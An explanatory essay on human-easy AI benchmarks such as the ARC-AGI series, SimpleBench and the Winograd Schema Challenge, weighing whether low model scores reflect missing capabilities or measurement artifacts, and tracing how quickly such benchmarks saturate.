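# When people solve a benchmark easily and AI models do not: missing capability or poor measurement

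## Human-easy benchmarks and the two readings of a low score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models with one another, and often with people. Many of the best-known benchmarks require expertise, such as doctoral-level science or competition mathematics. Some designers instead build human-easy benchmarks, made up of tasks that untrained people can do but that the best AI models at the time of release mostly cannot.

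A low model score on a human-easy benchmark has two readings. The model may lack an ability that people have, which is a capability gap, or the difference between human and model scores may come from how the test was built, presented, run or scored, which is a measurement artifact. Both can contribute to a single score. The distinction matters because the ARC-AGI series is the most prominent set of human-easy benchmarks, and its makers present the gap as a measure of how far AI still is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

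The human baseline is the score, or the number of moves, of a stated group of people, and the choice of group matters a good deal. On ARC-AGI-2, the second test in the series, the average person got 66 percent, while the pooled answers of five to ten people included a correct answer to every question. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the series, gave both figures in the Scientific American interview *AI's Achilles Heel*.

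An AI model rarely takes a benchmark on its own. A language model turns an input into an output and stops there, so a task with many steps needs software around the model, called a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software that writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and keeps track of the state of the task. The same model can get very different results with different harnesses.

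Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the top models all score near the ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-1, the oldest benchmark in the series, as close to saturation.

### What the tasks look like

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 cells by 30, in ten colours. A rule turns the left grid of each pair into the right one. The solver then gets a new left grid and has to produce the right one, with every cell correct. In task a85d4709, the grids are three cells by three, and every row of the input has one grey cell. In the output, each row takes on a colour determined by the position of its grey cell. The solver has to work out from the examples that position matters and which colour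 goes with each position.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the first test but requires longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or treating a shape as a symbol for something else. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for an average task from the first test and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, drops the worked examples and puts the player in a small video game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the coloured blocks are, or what counts as winning, and has to try things, watch what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The game waits for each move, so reaction speed doesn't matter. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial,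 and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In the game vc33, level one takes fewer than five moves and level six about fifty. The games are named with four-character codes because a descriptive title might reveal the goal. A model gets the frames and a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

SimpleBench is a text-only benchmark of more than 200 multiple-choice questions in plain English about space and time, social situations, and "linguistic adversarial robustness", its term for trick questions. In an invented example, a man in the kitchen drops six grapes into a paper cup with no bottom and carries the cup to the bedroom, and the test-taker must say how many grapes are in the bedroom. The answer depends on noticing that the grapes are on the kitchen floor, though the wording suggests an arithmetic problem. Nine people without special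 knowledge averaged 83.7 percent on the real questions. The best model on the SimpleBench page, Claude Fable, scored 81.9 percent, which is hardly a gap any more given that only nine people were tested.

### The case for a missing ability

The argument that such gaps show a missing capability goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper in which Chollet introduced the ARC tasks. He objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can make a system skilled at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge of the task, and that skill reveals little about how the system would handle anything else. Kamradt told Scientific American that programs that win at chess and Go cannot learn English.

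Chollet's definition, which ARC Prize still uses, therefore treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, relative to what it knew at the start (its priors), how much practice or data it has had (its experience), and how far the new tasks depart from that experience (the generalization difficulty). If two systems reach the same score, one after three examples and the other after a million, they are far from equally intelligent by this definition.

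A test of intelligence in this sense has to limit how much prior knowledge and experience can affect the score. The ARC designers limit the tasks to what psychologists call Core Knowledge: that objects hold together and persist, that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act with a purpose. ARC-AGI-3 has no letters, no numbers, no pictures of keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also wanted every game to be new. They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

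The argument from tasks like these works by elimination. People solve them, so the information on the screen is enough to solve them. The people had no special training, so a lack of expertise cannot explain the model's failure. The tasks are new, so the people did not remember the answers. That leaves the ability to work out something unfamiliar from very little evidence. The model failed where that ability would have been enough, so by this reasoning it has less of it than people do.

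The ARC Prize Foundation uses "residual gap" to mean what still separates current AI from human-level AGI, and it builds a new test when models catch up with the old one. Kamradt's similar working definition is that we have AGI when nobody can come up with problems that people can do and AI cannot. Under this definition, any such problem shows that we do not yet have AGI, but solving a particular benchmark is not enough to establish it. Kamradt was explicit that solving ARC-AGI-1 would not amount to AGI, because its puzzles cover one narrow domain.

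Chollet's argument rules out two explanations for a model's failure on an ARC task: that the task is impossible, and that it needs schooling. This makes the failure more informative than one on a graduate chemistry exam, which might only mean that the model never learned the chemistry. But these are the explanations that would occur to us if a person failed, and a machine can fail for reasons that no person would.

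### Performance and competence

Psychologists have faced this problem before, with babies and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) proposes borrowing their solution, which is to distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does when asked to use that knowledge (performance). The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. For example, a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb.

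Babies know that unsupported objects fall, but their behaviour can hide it. They drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, which they only had to watch, they stared longer at objects that floated without support. Chimpanzees' failure to learn spoken English may also be due only to their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure made the case for a missing ability considerably stronger.

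Firestone wanted the same "species-fair" treatment for machines, and he drew three ways of doing it from existing experiments: putting human limits on the machine, putting the machine's limits on people, or fitting the task to each. For example, image-recognition networks confidently labelled patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "some grey bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, people's choices agreed with the network's more often than chance would predict. In another case, people's ability to recognise a cropped photograph dropped suddenly below a certain patch size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. The first researchers took this for a basic difference in how people and machines see, but their patches came from experiments on people. When other researchers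 derived the patches from the networks instead, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

Some gaps remained even when the comparison was fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million training examples, while people need six. Firestone considered whether eyesight, answer options or a task made to suit humans could explain the difference, found that none did, and accepted it as a deep one. Earlier work had suggested that such visual reasoning requires feedback connections, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that these might not be necessary. So a carefully vetted failure is good evidence about the networks tested and weaker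 evidence about what networks of that kind could ever do. These networks were all image classifiers from the 2010s, so their scores are not direct evidence about current models, but the method can still be used on them.

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers are quick to suspect that a good score overstates what a language model can do, but slow to suspect that a bad score understates it. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistaken assumption that failing a test of some ability always means the ability is absent. An auxiliary condition is anything besides the tested ability that success requires.

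Some of their examples concern the form of the question. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, one can ask it which of two sentences is better or compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Hu and Frank did both, and comparing probabilities often gave the better result, since a model can track grammar without being good at judging it. Other examples concern the amount of computation. One experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about putting glow sticks into mason jars and needing larger jars because the ____ "were too big". It preferred "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more, with no retraining in between. Still other examples concern interference, in which a small network had already formed a general method for a type of arithmetic but leftover memorised answers kept spoiling its results.

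Lampinen (2023) provides the example that bears most directly on human baselines. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback beforehand, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had faced. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the human advantage had come entirely from this difference in preparation.

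We can't tell from one reversal how often this happens, and the same result won't necessarily hold for other benchmarks. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation gave its human players no task-specific instructions either, so the complaint about coaching largely doesn't apply there, though the test could be unfair in other ways.

### The form of the inference

Both sides can agree on one formula. Write A for the ability, C₁ to Cₙ for the auxiliary conditions, and S for success on the test. The designers of a benchmark assume that

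A and C₁ and C₂ and … and Cₙ → S

and then a model fails. What follows is

not A, or not C₁, or not C₂, or … or not Cₙ.

Logic alone does not say which. To get from "the model failed" to "the model lacks the ability", one has to show separately that every condition held. For human-easy benchmarks the list is fairly short:

- Fair selection. The tasks are a reasonable sample of what the ability covers, and nobody kept them just because particular models got them wrong.
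- Readable input. The model can make out the grid, picture or sentence well enough to reason about it.
- Adequate memory. In a task with many steps, the model still has access to what happened earlier.
- Adequate instructions. The model has as good an idea as the people had of what to do and how to answer.
- Sensible scoring. The rule gives credit to answers that display the ability and does not turn a small shortfall into a large one.

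Small doubts about the conditions add up quickly. As a made-up example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has some ability, is independently 90 percent sure of each of the five conditions, and assumes that the model passes if and only if it has the ability and all five conditions hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability anyway is 0.5 × 0.41 divided by 1 − 0.5 × 0.59, or about 29 percent, which is lower than 50 percent but still far from zero. With 99 percent confidence in each condition, the same failure lowers the probability to about 5 percent. The strength of the capability reading therefore depends heavily on how well someone has checked the conditions.

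When people solve a task, their success shows that the necessary conditions held for them, such as being able to see the grid, remember their last moves and understand what a game is. It doesn't show that those conditions hold for a model. Millière and Rathkopf stress that whether a demand is trivial depends on how the system works, and a demand that people don't even notice may cause a machine to fail.

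People disagree about which factors count as auxiliary demands. For Millière and Rathkopf, a factor counts if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. This rule is clear for grammar but much less clear for ARC-AGI-3, which sets out to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning together. Remembering what happened forty moves ago, for example, could be independent of exploring well or part of it. The ARC Prize Foundation gives models no tools on its official leaderboard, reasoning that people solve the games without them. Someone who considers memory separate from the abilities under test will reply that people already have their own memory when they play. Both positions are coherent, and they lead to different verdicts on the same score.

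### A real deficit under the wrong name

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability being tested or that the test conditions were unfair. It may also mean that the model, tested under fair conditions, lacks something other than the ability the benchmark's designers say they measure. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

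Webb and colleagues reported that language models match average human performance on letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models' scores fell when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which language models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If that is right, the low scores reflected a real inability to count reliably rather than a failure of analogy.

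The same objection applies to ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that a definition tied to one class of abstraction puzzle measures aptitude at those puzzles rather than general intelligence. The problem is easy to see on SimpleBench, where trick questions and questions about social situations count towards the same total, so a model that gets the trick questions wrong could look as if it lacked common sense.

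"Reasoning" may mean something different in a model than in a person. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an account of a workshop on measuring AI, borrows the term "jingle fallacy" from psychometrics for the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a word. Olawale Salaudeen, one of the organisers, thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that quite different traits explain the behaviour of models. When participants were asked to stand in different parts of a room to show how far they agreed with deliberately provocative statements, they turned out to have almost no shared view of what AI reasoning is, and without one a low score on a reasoning test is hard to interpret.

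### What a pass leaves open

The formula supports inferring success from ability, but not the reverse. A student can pass an exam by cheating, and a program with a giant table of sums can get every sum in the table right without being able to add. A high score on a human-easy benchmark is therefore also open to doubt, but not merely because the model used a method that people don't. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to deny a model an ability on that ground alone. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method. The program with the table cannot, because it fails on any sum outside its table.

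Beger and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI-1. They reasoned that a person who has grasped the rule of a puzzle can do more with it than fill in one grid. So for each of the 400 public training tasks, they asked five models to do five other things: write a program that carries out the rule, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, make up a new pair, repair a broken pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. On the ordinary task, the three proprietary models scored 84 to 89 percent and the other two scored 73 and 63 percent. Depending on the model, they succeeded at all five of the other exercises on only 21 to 58 percent of tasks. On one task, GPT-5.4 produced the correct grid but failed all five of the other exercises.

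Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 90 percent chance on each of five independent tests passes all five just 59 percent of the time. The researchers report a baseline of this kind next to their results. They also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort, which is again one of the auxiliary conditions. It is harder to explain away their finding that models often contradicted their own rule even when they had written it down correctly as a program. On 50 new puzzles the team made, the models passed all five parts in 1 to 8 percent of cases. The team kept a new puzzle only if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it, but solving it meant producing the right output grid. The check therefore does not show how many people would have passed the other five parts.

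## How quickly earlier human-easy benchmarks were solved

Researchers have been publishing human-easy benchmarks since at least 2011, so there is enough history to check how long the gaps between people and models lasted. On most of the ten well-known benchmarks below, models have reached the human score or come within a few points of it. This took from about two months to about eight years.

### Ten benchmarks, then and now

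The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. Each question contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the test-taker has to say what is too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so the test-taker cannot find the answer from grammar alone.

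SWAG gives the start of an everyday scene and four possible continuations, only one of which makes sense. The research group behind SWAG made a harder version, HellaSwag, after Google's language model BERT nearly matched people on the original within two months. SuperGLUE combines eight language tasks, including a set of Winograd questions. GAIA's questions have short factual answers that a person can find by searching and reading files. OSWorld tests models on ordinary tasks on a real computer, such as editing a spreadsheet.

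The human scores in the table come from different groups working under different conditions, so each is comparable only with the model scores in its own row.

| Benchmark | Launch | Human score | Best model near launch | When models reached the human score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2011 | About 92% | 58% (first contest, 2016) | Roughly level in 2019 | About 90% (2019) |
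| SWAG | August 2018 | 88% | 59% | Within two points in October 2018 | 86.3% (October 2018) |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 95.6% | 47.3% | Within half a point in March 2023 | 95.3% (March 2023) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | 71.5 | January 2021 | 90.3 (January 2021) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | No general-public score at launch | About 20% (2020) | No launch score to compare with | 97.5% (July 2026) |
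| GAIA | November 2023 | 92% | 15% | Not by February 2025 | 72.6% (February 2025) |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 72.4% | 12.2% | Not in 2025 | 66.3% (2025) |
| SimpleBench | October 2024 | 83.7% | 41.7% | Probably by September 2026 | 86.6% (September 2026, unconfirmed) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 66% (average person) | About 3% (May 2025) | By July 2026 | 90.4% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 100% (by definition of the score) | 0.5% | September 2026, with one of two harnesses | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

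Several of the latest scores are old. Researchers mostly stop reporting a benchmark once it no longer separates models, so the Winograd, SWAG, HellaSwag and SuperGLUE rows end around the time models caught up with humans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts frontier models at or above the human baseline on SuperGLUE and within 6 points of it on OSWorld. The OSWorld figure probably also understates current models, since OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, "sets a new frontier on computer and browser use". The GAIA figure is even older and is a poor guide to how well models do on it today.

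The size of the gap at launch was a poor predictor of how long it would last. SuperGLUE's 18-point gap took 20 months to close, while ARC-AGI-2's gap of about 63 points took at most 16 months. HellaSwag's 48-point gap took nearly four years. Newer benchmarks weren't consistently solved faster either, since SWAG, one of the oldest in the table, was solved the fastest.

### The three ARC-AGI tests

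Within the ARC-AGI series, though, each test was solved faster than the one before. Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow at first. The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the private test tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, programs of this type dominated for another three years. In the 2024 competition, 1,430 teams competed for more than $1 million in prizes, and the best score was 53.5 percent. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when allowed far more computation.

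Scores were low again on ARC-AGI-2. The best models scored about 3 percent in May 2025, and the winning team in that year's competition scored 24 percent with a small model of 4 billion parameters. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, though both results only matched earlier top scores, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

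Competition scores and commercial model scores should be tracked separately, because teams built the competition entries specifically for ARC, while commercial models are general products that ARC Prize tests from outside. Looking only at the 2025 competition, where no entry came near the 85 percent needed for the grand prize, would make ARC-AGI-2 seem much further from being solved than it was.

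When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 percent, and the three other models on the leaderboard scored between 0.1 and 0.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later raised the record to 7.8 percent, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2 percent in July. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, which accounts for part of the increase. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports, and 99.9 percent with a second harness that used OpenAI's own memory features.

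The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent took less than six months, and the two scores appear to be directly comparable. In March, the model's entire reply carried over to its next turn. September's Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. These descriptions are consistent with the same setup, but ARC Prize does not explicitly say that it left the harness unchanged, and small changes of this kind can affect scores.

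The score also depends on how much a model reasons before each move. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent at the highest reasoning setting, 38.6 percent at the medium and 17.5 percent at the lowest. With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2 percent, so more reasoning did not always help. A table of best scores therefore shows each model at its most favourable setting, and a typical user of the same model may get much worse results.

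### Has SimpleBench been passed?

OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7 percent on SimpleBench in late 2024. The test has 213 questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI, so blind guessing would score about 17 percent. In June 2026, Claude Fable took first place with 81.9 percent, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 79.6 percent, according to Mikhail Doroshenko, who tracks AI leaderboards in a newsletter.

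A model may since have passed the human score of 83.7 percent, but the evidence is uncertain. Tabbit, a company that makes an AI browser, copied the SimpleBench leaderboard on 8 September 2026. Its copy lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6, but Tabbit labels these figures unverified. The introduction on SimpleBench's own site still lists Claude Fable as the top model and omits the higher scores.

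Even if 86.6 percent is right, it is hard to say that the model is better than people at these questions. Nine people answered 25 randomly chosen questions each, which makes 225 answers. If we treat those answers as independent, the standard error of the human score is

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025,

so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 79 to 89 percent. The true interval is probably wider, because people differ from one another. All four of the model scores from 81.9 to 86.6 percent fall inside it, so the most one can say is that the best models do about as well as these nine people did.

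### How common saturation is

Ten hand-picked benchmarks could easily mislead. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) more systematically studied 60 text benchmarks. Most were not human-easy, and many needed expertise, so the study gives a base rate for benchmarks in general.

They define saturation in the usual way, as the point where the top models score near the ceiling and cannot be told apart statistically. They leave out human scores, partly because good ones are often unavailable and partly because a benchmark can still distinguish between models that have outperformed people.

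To measure saturation, they take the score of the best model, s₁, and of the fifth best, s₅, both between 0 and 1, and ask whether the difference is large compared with the noise. The noise depends on the number of questions n. They estimate it as

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n ).

Then they divide the difference by the noise and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

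S = exp(−R²).

If the top five models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As their scores spread out, S drops towards 0. In the study, a benchmark counts as saturated when S is at least 0.7, meaning the best and fifth-best models are at most about 0.6 standard errors apart.

The formula for SE divides by the square root of n, while the textbook version divides by n. The researchers chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and with the textbook formula the largest would almost never count as saturated. The choice can change whether a benchmark counts as saturated. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 90 and 86 percent. With √n, SE is about 0.10 and S is about 0.86, so the benchmark is saturated. With n, SE is about 0.023 and S is about 0.05, so it isn't.

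By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them with an S of 0.9 or more. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √n to n, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92). Only 18 percent stayed at the same saturation level out of five, though they note that most moved just one level up or down. Even so, the finding that nearly half were saturated is rough and depends on a somewhat arbitrary setting, while the ranking is more reliable.

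### Saturation and stagnation

Top models can also have similar scores well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. This can happen because the models share a limitation, the evaluation is noisy, or the benchmark is defective. Unlike a saturated benchmark, a stagnated one can become useful again when a new kind of model appears.

ARC-AGI-3 was an extreme case when it came out. Its four launch scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 percent over 55 games. Putting the highest and lowest into the formula gives an S of about 0.98, which would count as "very high saturation" even though the models had scored close to zero. This is only an illustration, since the index uses five models and was applied to text benchmarks. Four months later, the record had risen from 7.8 to 30.2 percent in one step, and the test separated models very well.

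The index cannot distinguish these two situations because it uses the best score so far in place of the real ceiling. The researchers acknowledge that a high S can occur at a low score, and that reliable estimates of the real ceiling are rarely available. So models may have been stuck on some of the 29 benchmarks. Stagnation needs careful interpretation on human-easy benchmarks, because several companies' models all failing at about the same level looks like a lasting limit even when it is temporary. On ARC-AGI-3, it lasted a few months.

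### Age and private test data

Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, but age made little difference in the raw numbers. Of the benchmarks released in the last 24 months, 42.9 percent were already saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than 60 months old. The mean index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This difference was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many properties at once, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects, with larger tests less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of optimising against a fixed target bring the top scores closer together, but they say their analysis does not identify the cause.

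The researchers found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with private test questions and those with public ones, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a single benchmark changes the private saturation rate by 25 percentage points. A sample this small could reveal only a very large protective effect, so failing to find one is not good evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

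Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. The study names ARC-AGI as still unsaturated despite long exposure, but Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

### What the record supports

Every human-easy benchmark is, by definition, unsolved by AI models when it is released, so being unsolved at that point is no evidence of how long the gap between people and models will last. Such evidence builds up slowly, and only as new generations of models fail to solve the benchmark.

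Suppose, for the sake of an example, that 10 percent of human-easy benchmarks reflect a lasting limit and never get solved, and that half of the remaining unsolved ones get solved every two years. If a benchmark is still unsolved after one year, the chance that it reflects a lasting limit is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^(1/2)) ≈ 14 percent,

hardly more than at the start. After eight years it is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁴) ≈ 64 percent.

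These numbers are invented, and someone who starts by assuming that lasting limits are common will get higher ones. But models caught up on the Winograd Schema Challenge after about eight years and on ARC-AGI-1 after about five, so years of poor results on a benchmark do not prove a permanent barrier.

These gaps could have reflected missing capabilities even though they later closed. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, the ARC Prize Foundation reports that language models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. If the low scores had only been due to a fault in the test that designers later corrected, those models should have improved too. It seems much more likely that newer models could do something older ones could not, although training on similar tasks may account for part of the rise.

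How quickly a benchmark was solved doesn't by itself show whether models had lacked a capability or the benchmark had measured them poorly. A flaw in the test harness may be fixed in an afternoon or go unnoticed for years, and a missing ability may appear with the next model or take a decade to develop. The record does undermine the inference from "models cannot do this now" to "models of this kind will not be able to do it for a long time", which needs evidence beyond the score.

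The ten benchmarks in the table also amount to fewer than ten independent cases. Three are ARC tests, two are versions of SWAG, and SuperGLUE includes Winograd questions. Better pre-trained language models raised scores on all four of the older language benchmarks, and step-by-step reasoning helped on several of the later ones. Two or three advances in AI may each have solved a group of benchmarks, which makes it harder to predict what will happen with a task that none of those advances has helped with.

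### The bias towards famous benchmarks

People remember famous benchmarks, and solved benchmarks are more likely to be famous. Companies like to report tests on which their new model improves. If every model stays at 5 percent on a test for years, companies have no progress to announce, so the test may be forgotten and left out of lists like the one above. Companies may also work harder on famous tests, so models would solve those sooner than an obscure test of the same skill. Both effects make gaps between people and models look shorter-lived than they are.

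The 60 benchmarks studied by Akhtar and colleagues share this problem. The team found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major AI developers, kept those that appeared in at least five reports, and added widely cited ones and some others to fill gaps. They also required an up-to-date leaderboard, and they acknowledge that widely adopted benchmarks may be overrepresented. After they controlled for age, citation count had no significant association with saturation, which is mildly reassuring. But the comparison is only between well-known and very well-known benchmarks, so it provides no evidence about those that nobody uses.

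Some selection bias works the other way. If the latest models pass a new test that people find easy, its designer will probably not publish it. Counting these unpublished tests would make models look better at human-easy tasks than the table suggests. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

Tasks that involve looking at things or handling them are the least represented. The 60 benchmarks were all text-only, and of the ten in the table, only OSWorld and arguably the ARC tests have a large visual component. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, compared with 89.4 percent of a set of simulated ones. The same report puts the best AI score on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, at 50.1 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for people. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a test in which staff laid out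 the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models scored around 40 percent, and the group's informal trials suggest that people can do the task in well under half an hour.

Epoch AI judges that visual and spatial reasoning lags behind reasoning about text but is improving rapidly. If so, models may solve these tests as they did the earlier ones, only later. The newest is Humanity's Sixth Sense, which has 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car will fit through a gap. People score 93.1 percent and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scores 53.6 percent, according to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report. The benchmark came out in October 2026, so no newer generation of models has been tested on it yet.

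## Why those benchmarks were solved: new abilities, shortcuts and training on similar tasks

A benchmark score can rise because a new model has an ability that earlier models lacked. It can also rise because the model has found a shortcut, a way to get the right answers without that ability, or because its developers trained it on many similar tasks. Usually more than one of these causes contributes.

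Why a benchmark was solved affects how we should interpret the earlier gap between people and models. If a new model reaches the human score through a shortcut, it may lack the ability being tested, as the older models may well have. In that case, the older models' low scores were accurate, and the capability gap remains even though the scores now match.

### Word associations and give-away answers

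Levesque tried to rule out shortcuts when he designed the Winograd Schema Challenge. Because the two versions of a sentence have different answers, a program that uses a shortcut such as always picking the nearest noun gets only one of them right, which is no better than guessing. He also excluded pairs that a program could solve by counting how often words occur together. A question about whether a racecar or a school bus was going fast would not qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same text.

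Some unsuitable sentences got in anyway. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Trichelair and colleagues had people check the standard set of 273 sentences and found 37 that simple word statistics could solve. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without understanding what happened.

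But these 37 sentences can't explain most of the progress. A program that solved all of them and guessed on the other 236 would average (37 + 118) / 273, or about 57 percent. The system that scored 90.1 percent in November 2019 must have got at least 209 of the other 236 right. It was using more than obvious word pairs, though it may have been using subtler patterns in text rather than an understanding of trees and roofs.

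*Back to Square One* (2021), by Elazar and colleagues, gives three reasons to doubt the progress: lax scoring, remaining flaws in the test sentences, and knowledge that leaked in from the models' huge training texts. Kocijan and colleagues report that the models' scores dropped significantly when Elazar and colleagues changed the task, the training and the scoring to correct for these problems. The experiment covered only models trained on labelled examples, so it is weak evidence about later models. The objection to leaked knowledge is also debatable, since people bring knowledge from outside the test too.

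Training on similar sentences also helped. Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 by fine-tuning a language model, or training it further on a narrower set of examples. The group that reached 90.1 percent six months later had collected about 44,000 Winograd-style sentences of its own. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted something like this in a 2011 email to Ernest Davis, who wrote many of the original sentences. He expected engineers to find "clever tricks" for this one type of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language.

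Kocijan, Davis and their co-authors, some of whom had helped to create the challenge, now agree with him. They had assumed that a program would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people use it to do so. They no longer take a high score as proof of common sense. The 2016 contest entries did little better than chance, and those low scores were accurate because the programs had virtually no common sense.

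In SWAG, people had written the right endings and a language model had written the wrong ones. Zellers and colleagues, who made SWAG, trained BERT on the endings without the scenes they were supposed to continue. It still picked the right ending about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 87 percent with the scene and 25 percent for guessing. BERT could get most of its score from differences between human and machine writing, so its near-human result on SWAG was poor evidence of common sense.

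### Reasoning before answering on ARC-AGI-1

The ARC Prize Foundation attributes the rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores to a new ability called test-time reasoning, which means working through a problem in writing before answering. From 2019 to 2024, AI companies improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text, and this did little for their ARC-AGI-1 scores. According to the Foundation, a model that answers immediately can only recall and blend patterns from its training data, which doesn't help much on a puzzle with a new rule. A model that reasons first can propose a rule, check it against the example grids and try another if it fails. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first models to show this improvement, and models that don't reason before answering still do poorly. If the Foundation is right, the low scores before 2024 reflected a real capability gap.

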